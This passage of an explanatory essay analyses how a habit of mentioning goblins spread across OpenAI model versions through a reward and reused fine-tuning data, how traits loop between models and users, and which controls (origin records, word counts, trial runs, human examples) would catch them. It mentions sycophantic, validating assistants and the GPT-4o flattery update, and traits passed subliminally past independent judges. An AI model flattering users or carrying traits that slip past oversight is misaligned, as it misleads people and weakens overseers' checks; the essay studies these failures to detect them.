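Each step of OpenAI's explanation rests on a measurement, but the measurements don't fully establish the causes.

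| Step | What OpenAI measured | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The reward encouraged creature words | Higher scores for them in 76.2% of datasets | How much higher, and whether the creatures or the playful style around them earned the score |
| The habit spread beyond Nerdy | A similar relative rise in training samples without the Nerdy prompt | Whether something else raised both |
| Reuse in SFT strengthened the habit | Many creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data | How often GPT-5.5 would have mentioned goblins without those examples |

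The uncertainty about SFT matters most for estimating the loop factor. The published figures fit either a factor above 1 or a factor below 1 combined with a reward that pushed in the same direction for several versions. The rise in GPT-5.5 doesn't settle this, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was still in use when it trained that model. OpenAI could have settled it by training two copies of GPT-5.5 without the reward, one with the creature examples and one without them, and comparing the results.

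The figures for individual personalities also complicate the claim that the habit spread. PC Gamer reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% in Nerdy, 737% in Quirky, 265% in Friendly and 64% in the default personality, and fell in Efficient and Professional. These figures are compatible with the nearly equal rise that OpenAI saw during training, because they compare two finished versions and each personality has its own instructions, which may encourage or suppress playful language. But most users saw a far smaller increase than Nerdy users did.

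*How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* (Bogdanovici) lists other missing information, including absolute rates, confidence intervals, and how much the prompt, the reward, SFT and users who imitated the model each contributed to the effect. Without absolute rates, a 175% rise could mean a few extra goblins per thousand answers or a few per million.

It is also unclear whether people or an automated system gave the high scores. *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird* (Oks, 2026) and Mother Jones both attribute them to human raters, but OpenAI's post doesn't identify the source. Oks's broader explanation applies in either case. A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which part earned it, so training can reinforce the goblin reference along with the good explanation it appeared in.

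### The slower loop through people

People can also carry a trait from one model to the next. A customer who reads the assistant's emails every week may pick up its phrases, or its opinion that resoling is a waste of money. When she writes to the shop again, her message enters the training data labeled as new human text, and the team has no reason to doubt the label because she wrote the message herself.

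Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop can make a whole population confident of something false. In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number, such as the average delivery time. Each user combines her own measurements with the AI's estimate, while the AI keeps learning from the users' estimates. The users treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already includes theirs, so they count their own evidence twice, and the AI then learns from the result.

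Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. One unit of confidence in the AI adds λ₂ units to each user, and each user passes a share λ₁ of that back. One full trip around the loop therefore multiplies confidence by

```
(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂
```

This is a loop factor for confidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if the factor is at most 1 and never do if it is above 1. With 100 customers and both weights at 0.1, it is exactly 1. If one weight rises to 0.11, the factor becomes 1.1, and after 50 trips the confidence from the first measurements has grown 117-fold. If the first few parcels happened to be slow, later ones hardly change anybody's mind. Adding users doesn't automatically push the factor above 1, though, because people may trust each source less as the group grows.

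The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, as well as an authority that summarised everyone's views and announced the result. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows how such a loop could work, but not that people behave this way, because the "people" were language models with instructions on how far to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence from outside. The simulation also didn't retrain any model. Instead, the authority read everyone's latest opinions.

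Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations from a site that gave people access to ChatGPT for a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version, although other measures of variety gave mixed results for one of the switches. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant.

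Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and aren't sure why variety dropped. A new version can change what people write about for many reasons, such as doing a particular task better. The data can't show that the new version had learned narrower views from earlier users, the step that would make the loop self-reinforcing.

A newer theory suggests that retraining on users' text need not make them more alike. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, assume that each writer has a fixed preferred style r and moves a share λ of the way from it toward the assistant's style q. The gap between two writers is then

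```
[(1 − λ)·r_1 + λ·q] − [(1 − λ)·r_2 + λ·q] = (1 − λ)·(r_1 − r_2)
```

When two customers shift their writing toward an assistant's style by the same proportion, the remaining gap between them doesn't depend on that style. Suppose one customer prefers to open 90% of her emails with "Dear" and another only 10%, and both move halfway toward the assistant. If the assistant always uses "Dear" 80% of the time, they end up at 85% and 45%. If the shop keeps retraining it equally on both customers' emails, it settles at 50% and they end up at 70% and 30%. Sharing one assistant reduces the gap from 80 points to 40 in both cases, and retraining changes only the midpoint.

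In this model, a change in the assistant's style returns multiplied by λ, and λ is below 1 because the assistant averages its users' styles. In Qiu and colleagues' model, confidence adds up across users, so the factor can exceed 1. The reassuring result also depends on writers keeping their original preferences. If those preferences move toward the assistant, the gap can continue to close.

The evidence that models influence people's writing is stronger than the evidence that this influence feeds back into the models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which help from a model made people's writing more alike and influenced the views they expressed. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Sourati and colleagues in which rewriting by models reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%.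 However, variation in scientific papers on one large archive began to fall before ChatGPT's release, so model use can't explain the whole trend.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines code submitted to competitions on the data-science site Kaggle. The wording of the code had become more similar, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches had converged. Similar wording alone is therefore weak evidence that people have started to think alike.

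People's ratings may bring the influence back into training more directly than their writing does. Wu and colleagues describe experiments with 2,405 participants in which validating advice made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Participants still preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more. If a company trains on such preferences, the next model will validate people more, even if nobody has copied the earlier model's wording. None of these studies followed a trait from a model to its users and into the next model.

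### Records and restarts

To find where a trait came from, a team needs to know which model wrote each training example. A useful record includes the exact model version, its system prompt and sampling settings, the curator that kept the answer, and any human edits. The team can then compare how often a trait occurs in each source and remove one source without deleting the others. At 200 bytes per record, last month's 200,000 answers would need only 40 megabytes, so the main difficulty is preserving the record every time someone copies or rewrites the data.

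The goblin case gives indirect evidence that this works, since OpenAI first narrowed down the cause by sorting answers by personality. But a record doesn't alert anyone to a problem by itself. It is also wrong if a rater secretly pastes in chatbot text, and it can't show that a customer learned a phrase from the assistant.

In Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments, restarting each round from the original model mostly stopped planted traits from growing. But a team that does this must repeat the training and may lose improvements that its current data don't contain.

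Restarting from a pre-trained base model doesn't stop a trait that is passed on through the fine-tuning data. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its updates to GPT-4o began from a pre-trained base model. If it trained the GPT-5 models the same way, the goblin trait persisted despite a restart.

### Human examples and human questions

A protected set of human-written examples lowers the loop factor by diluting the model's own answers. If the factor is f without human examples, and a share h of the training set consists of human examples free of the trait, then a model that copies the mixture in proportion has a factor of

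```
f · (1 − h)
```

More than a sixth of the training set has to be human-written to bring a factor of 1.2 below 1. If the shop trained on the 15,000 answers that customers liked and the 2,000 staff corrections, the factor would be about 1.06, so flattery would still grow. To get below 1, staff could write more than 1,000 additional corrections, which would take over 100 hours. The team could instead use fewer than 10,000 of the liked answers, which takes no staff time but discards some useful examples.

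Much smaller sets can preserve old skills. Pope's early research agenda on supervising AI systems that improve other AI systems cites an experiment in which replaying 1% of the old data kept almost all of a model's earlier performance. Diluting the loop by 1% would only reduce a factor of 1.2 to 1.19, though. Pope also warns that if a system keeps choosing which old examples to retain, its choices can accumulate bias. The system should therefore have no control over the set, but staff must still remove outdated examples, such as those with a 30-day returns period.

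A test becomes less informative with repeated use, because its questions can leak into the training data and the team learns to tune the model to them. Staff could therefore write 300 new questions for each release and put them to the current assistant and several older ones. Since all versions get the same questions, any difference in their results comes from the models or from chance, rather than from a change in what customers ask. At six minutes per question, this takes 30 hours.

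New questions help only if somebody measures the right thing in the answers, which OpenAI failed to do before the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Counting words across versions

Counting words takes little effort and can reveal a habit that nobody thought to test for. The team compares how often each word or phrase occurs in successive versions, ideally on the same questions, and checks any increases against human writing of the same kind. Wu and colleagues recommend such matched comparisons because a technical term or a reassurance may be frequent for good reason. They also recommend recording the exact version. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Xiaomi replaced it with a less repetitive version under the same name, so a record of the name alone would not show which version was tested.

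Detecting a change in how often a model uses a rare word takes a large sample. Suppose a word appears once in 1,000 answers and its use rises by 175%, as "goblin" did. In a test of 1,000 answers, the expected count goes from 1 to 2.75, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 10,000 answers, it goes from 10 to 27.5, which is much less likely to happen by chance. Checking many words also produces false alarms. If the team tracks 50,000 words and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will be flagged by chance alone, so it makes sense to concentrate on large increases that persist into the next version.

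Word counts miss habits that don't depend on particular words. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an opinion piece, argues that people noticed the goblin habit only because it involved a single searchable noun. A change in how often a model calls its tools or how confident it sounds would be harder to spot. The team should therefore also track answer length, formatting, confidence and variety. It needs more than one measure of variety, because Burtch's data showed convergence in wording but not in approach.

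### Other curators and trial runs

A curator from another model family may reject a habit that one from the assistant's own family would favor, if its mistakes are independent of the assistant's. A second judge would cost the shop a few hundred dollars a month, plus staff time to examine the disagreements.

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through text unrelated to the trait, so even an independent judge can't catch it. For the same reason, deleting every example that mentions a goblin may not remove all of a model's tendency to mention them.

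A trial run tests a new batch of data before the team adds it to the main training set. The team trains one small model with the batch and another without it, then compares their answers. If the team also puts those answers through its usual selection process, it can estimate the loop factor directly.

Two trial runs on a tenth of the data would add about a fifth to the cost of training. Chance can hide or imitate an effect, as the planted-trait experiments showed, and running each trial three times to guard against this would raise the added cost to about three fifths. A small model may also react differently from the large one, and some harmful effects appear only after a second or third round. Trial runs are therefore most useful when the team already has a reason to suspect a batch.

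### When the controls would have caught the goblins

The published timeline is detailed enough for a rough judgement of each control.

| Control | Probable effect on the goblin habit | Earliest opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts by version and personality | Would have caught it | After GPT-5.1 launched, November 2025 |
| Records of each example's origin | Would have sped up the search and shown which sources to remove | Once the November count had raised suspicion |
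| Trial run on reused answers | Would probably have caught it if somebody counted the words | Before GPT-5.5's SFT |
| Fresh human questions | Might have caught it with many answers per question and a word count | Before GPT-5.1 launched |
| Curator from another family | Uncertain, since it might also have found goblins suitably nerdy | While OpenAI was testing the Nerdy reward |
| Protected human examples | Would have weakened the effect of SFT but left the reward in place | Each time OpenAI assembled an SFT set |
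| Restarting | Little, because the reward and the reused answers would have remained | At the start of each version's training |

Word counts revealed the habit in November 2025, but OpenAI didn't trace the cause until after GPT-5.4 launched the following March. The team lacked a rule for following up on suspicious counts. For example, they could have split any large increase by system prompt, then checked which rewards favoured the word. Both checks use existing answers, so they take far fewer resources than another training run. If the goblins were already concentrated in the Nerdy personality in November, these checks could have identified the reward about four months earlier, perhaps in time to keep the creature examples out of GPT-5.5's training data.
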